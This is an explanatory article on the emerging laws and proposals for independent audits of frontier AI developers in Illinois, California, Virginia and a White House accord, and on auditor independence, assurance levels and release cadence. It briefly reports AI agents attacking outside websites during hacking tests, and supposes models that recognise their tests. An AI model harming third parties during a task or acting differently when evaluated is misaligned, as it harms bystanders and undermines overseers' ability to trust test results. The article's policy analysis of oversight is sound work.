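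The act requires each developer to follow the framework it wrote for itself, so the audit criteria come partly from the act and partly from the company. Suppose developer A promises not to release a model that can complete more than 10% of a set of dangerous hacking tasks, and developer B sets its limit at 50%. If each releases a model that completes 30%, A's auditor has to report a deviation while B's can report compliance, even though the models are equally dangerous on this measure. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which gives a critical auditor some room to object to B's limit.

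The act requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". For accountants, that phrase refers to a published set of rules. Nobody has written an equivalent for frontier models, so two auditors could interpret the requirement very differently.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting contract would count. It requires no cooling-off period or auditor rotation, and the developer can choose a different auditor every year.

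The rules on access are stronger. The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take notes or make copies will struggle to keep the kind of working papers that let inspectors recheck a financial audit.

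The auditor's report must cover the method, the information reviewed, any conflicts of interest, the names of the staff involved and any material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security from the copy. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

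A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The act doesn't assign anyone to inspect the auditors, and it doesn't penalize anyone for a bad audit.

### What a new model triggers in Illinois

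A new frontier model does not trigger an audit, but the developer must publish, before or when it deploys the model, a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The same duty applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model.

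The EU AI Act itself defines a substantial modification. Illinois instead asks each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. A developer could set a high threshold and release many smaller updates without reporting any of them. The yearly auditor can at least check whether the developer followed its own rule, by listing every version in service and looking for the report on each.

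Safety incidents don't trigger an audit either. A developer must report a critical incident to the state within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it finds that people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These reports reach officials sooner than an audit would, but they contain only what the developer chooses to include.

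The act does not state whether the auditor's conclusion covers a single date or the whole year, and it sets no expiry date. In practice, each audit will probably be current until the next one replaces it.

### California: rules for the auditors

California already required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 cover the people who would check those developers.

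Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, a process close to accreditation. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Applicants will have to describe their staff's qualifications and the tests and measures they propose to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report.

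No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers a larger reward. One would have given certified developers a defence against some civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That defence would have given companies a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, and it might have protected them even after the model changed. The enacted law lets courts decide how much an old audit proves.

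The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to state which standards they apply, keep their evidence for at least ten years, and describe in each report what they could not examine. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register. Registration is weak evidence of competence because the information comes mostly from the applicants, and the state must publish a statement that it does not endorse them.

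The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not evaluate a system, process or control that it materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- Nobody working on an audit may look for a job with the client or accept one until the audit is over.
- A firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the past 12 months, that person worked for the client and had a material part in what the firm is auditing.

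An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so an evaluator can go to work for a developer immediately after auditing it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence standards instead of the new rules.

Registered auditors must also suggest fixes for each fault they find, where appropriate, which ISO certifiers may not do. Under AB 1405, an auditor that gives very detailed advice might break the ban on evaluating its own work, although the text doesn't define where advice becomes design.

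In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The Illinois audits begin eight months later, so an Illinois auditor who needs to show what "best practices" are could point to California's criteria.

### The November recommendations, and Virginia

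In his order, Newsom also asked four experts whether California should go further. The ideas he put to them included placing verification organisations inside the laboratories and having outsiders verify the safety documents that developers file, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House technology official, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

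The governor published their recommendations on 18 November. They want the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, which now set their own, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

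CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several recommendations about auditors. The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider having officials assign auditors to developers, as Gujarat's regulator does with factories. CalMatters' list does not include on-site auditors.

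The experts also suggest a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which would help fund a public computing service. Developers will have to pay it if audits are compulsory, but if audits are voluntary, the surcharge could work against their other proposals by making an audit more expensive for the developers willing to commission one.

None of these recommendations is law, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. If they adopted the baseline standards, California's auditors would have a minimum that applies whatever a company writes in its own framework, which Illinois has not provided.

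Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend a law. Transparency Coalition, which advised on the Illinois and California bills, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that it expects Virginia's legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### The White House Accord

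On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to computer systems.
2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
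3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large listed companies control their finances in much the same way, with managers, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee hires and pays the outside auditor, and a public board inspects the auditor's work. As National Law Review describes it, the accord only has the company "partner with" an auditor, and nobody inspects that auditor's work.

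The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It also does not list auditors, set a test of their independence, specify an audit method or require publication of the result. Desai, whose firm sells this kind of assessment, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, which customers might then take as an endorsement of the whole system.

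The board committee is a useful addition, because directors can challenge managers who want to release a model quickly. However, the accord does not specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious fault. A committee that reads the report, asks for a plan and allows the release would probably comply.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord raises the possibility of turning the four steps into law. To do so, Congress would have to decide who may audit and how, which the accord leaves open.

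| | Illinois act | California's two laws | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | No, but they have promised to |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the act and the company's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether the company's controls work |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer | Presumably the developer |
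| Who checks the auditor | Nobody under the act | A state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | Nobody |
| What ends the result's validity | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

### Pledges to embed evaluators

An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer's company over a long period, could watch a model change during training and see how staff respond to a bad test result. A yearly auditor would mostly have to reconstruct those events from records.

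In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development, and the company committed to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month. Both pledges are voluntary. The accord the two companies signed later in September mentions an external auditor or evaluator, but National Law Review still lists whether the signatories will carry out meaningful audits as an open question.

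The value of the pledges depends on their terms. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards on these terms, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. They want evaluators to have full editorial control over what they publish and to disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want developers to admit several groups of evaluators and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. Having several groups would make it harder for a developer to punish one for an unfavourable report, since the others would probably notice the same fault.

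Embedding can also make auditors less strict. Supplier inspectors were more lenient at sites they already knew, and an auditor who shares an office with the developer's staff for a year may become reluctant to embarrass colleagues.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed design for these audits. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Many of the paper's 45 or so contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from such audits, and most contributors have not endorsed every claim in the paper.

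The audit covers the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. In 2026, for example, AI agents attacked outside websites while being tested for their ability to hack, according to Jefferson Public Radio. An auditor who looked only at products on sale would have had no reason to examine those tests.

The paper grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), because an auditor who can check a company's documents knows more than one who only reads them. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mostly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation.

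| Level | What distinguishes it | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies more on the company's information | The best of current practice, and the suggested minimum |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a wider view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | Not yet feasible |
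| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help readers in the same way as accountants' distinction between an audit and a review. If developer A has an AAL-1 report and developer B an AAL-2 report, and neither auditor found a serious fault, readers have more reason to trust B. But even the best audits available today cannot rule out that a developer deceived the auditor about something important. An Illinois auditor who certifies compliance in 2028 may have to admit the same limitation.

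The paper's proposed rules on independence go further than any of the 2026 laws. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. A cooling-off period would apply to people moving in either direction between auditors and developers, restoring a protection California's legislators dropped. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the developer selected.

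Payment is the least settled part. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to developers paying their own auditors, but they do not commit to one in their summary. They also propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

The paper's rule that a finding lapses once an important assumption fails is easiest to apply when software can check the assumption. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model refuses requests for help with biological weapons, assuming a particular filter is on. Software could check the filter's settings and the model's responses every day. If the developer replaced the filter, the finding would lapse at once, even if the next deep review were ten months away. The developer would have to let this software keep running after the auditors left, and somebody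 outside the company would have to see its results.

### The auditors' money, staff and access

Some evaluators worry about their independence. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

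Both remarks are about access as much as money. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, and SB 813 directs its agency to consider the same ban, but an evaluator that takes no fee can still lose access after a critical report. The Illinois act gives an auditor a legal right to the documents it needs, but no right to return the next year. Having state officials assign the auditors, as California's experts suggest, would address the pressure this puts on auditors more directly than any rule about fees.

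Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present arrangement to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She thinks companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Evaluators paid from a pool would still depend on the developer for access.

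The Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines, as Jefferson Public Radio describes them, call for experts in fields from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health, and for auditors who can examine a company's incentives. Few organisations are likely to have all of these specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators subcontract or form consortia, which could widen their expertise but would make it harder to tell who is responsible for the audit's conclusion.

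A government evaluator would also have a capacity problem. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comment on one proposed framework, discusses a requirement that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would matter only as far as CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with the developers.

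### A yearly audit and a release every six weeks

Suppose a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model every six weeks, starting on 1 January 2028, for a total of nine that year. An auditor examines the whole of 2028 and delivers a report at the end of March 2029, and the developer publishes it at the end of April. By then the newest model in the report is almost five months old, and the developer has released three more. If customers move quickly to each new version, few are still using a model the auditor examined.

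Financial audits also come late, but readers can still use last year's accounts because a company's debts and customers usually change gradually. A new model can have an ability that the old one lacked, so a developer's finding that one model cannot help an amateur build a weapon may not hold for the next.

Auditing every release would deal with this, but it would take a lot of auditors' time. If each review kept one team busy for three weeks, nine reviews would take 27 weeks, so the team could not quite serve two such developers in a year. The reviews would also delay releases unless the auditors worked alongside the developer during training.

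Auditing the company's safety process seems to avoid the difficulty. Suppose the framework requires a team to test every model for dangerous abilities before release and lets a named executive block the release. An auditor can check all nine decisions from 2028 and report that the team ran the tests and the executive saw the results. If the company keeps following the same process, the finding is some evidence about the tenth model, which no auditor has seen.

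That evidence is weaker than it looks. A process that worked for the old models may be inadequate for a new one, for example because the tests have become too easy or the model recognises them. Staff who followed the rules when there was little competitive pressure may skip them when a competitor is about to release a better model. The developer can also change the process.

A developer's framework might forbid it to release a model that completes more than 20% of its dangerous hacking tasks. If a new model completes 28%, the developer can raise the limit to 30% and release the model. Under the Illinois act, it then has 30 days to publish the changed framework with a justification, and it must summarise its risk assessment in the model's transparency report. The public can see what happened and the auditor can mention it in the yearly report, but the developer has complied with the act unless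 it lied about the risk.

A baseline standard set by the state would close this gap, because the developer could not raise the state's limits. A regulator could also require a new audit whenever a developer loosened its framework. That would happen much less often than the release of a new model, so it would take far less of the auditors' time than auditing every model.

A process audit makes the developer's tests more believable if the auditor repeats a few of them and checks that the developer recorded the failures, but it doesn't replace testing the models. A shorter outside test at each major release, with automatic monitoring in between, would probably be enough for most updates. The developer should not be the only one to decide which releases count as major.

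### For and against a legal duty

One objection is that the laws have come too early. BSA, which represents software companies, opposed SB 813 because it considered a state-specific framework for verification organisations premature. It welcomed late amendments that removed a proposed state AI commission and made clear that no developer has to undergo an audit. BSA's members would bear part of the cost of stricter rules, but sources with less at stake give some support to its point about timing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems "an open technical and policy challenge" and notes that it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

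If particular tests were written into law now, regulators might have to enforce poor ones for years. This is a good reason not to prescribe tests in law, but a weaker reason not to require developers to admit a competent outside auditor, because the law can let the auditor choose the tests. National Law Review expects a requirement for effective controls and independent testing to age better than detailed technical rules.

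A more serious objection, from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, is that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. New York's bias audits fit this pattern, since many employers published the required ratio and little else. A developer forced into an audit may hand over only the documents the statute lists, and may be less interested in hearing about its faults than one that invited the evaluator in.

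Bauer-Kahan sees the opposite danger, that developers may test their models to reassure the public without really wanting to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. Her argument is stronger for companies that would otherwise refuse to be audited or would stop after the first bad report, because a voluntary scheme can't compel them to continue. The accord's signatories, for example, could leave it at any time without penalty.

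Both sides have a point, but about different companies, and a law could cover both kinds. It could set a minimum that every large developer must meet, as Illinois does, and offer more careful developers something they value, such as a government contract, for giving evaluators deeper access. Brundage and colleagues want governments to build audits into their purchasing to create this kind of incentive. The minimum would have to be high enough for meeting it to be meaningful, which the first Illinois audits may not achieve if each company writes most of its own criteria.

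Several American states could also end up with conflicting requirements. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws, and a developer that needed a separate audit for each state would waste scarce auditors on nearly identical work. The Illinois act partly addresses this by letting a developer comply instead with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

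An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Members of Congress have also introduced bills. A federal law with weaker audit requirements would not count as a substitute under the Illinois act, but Congress could still override the state law.
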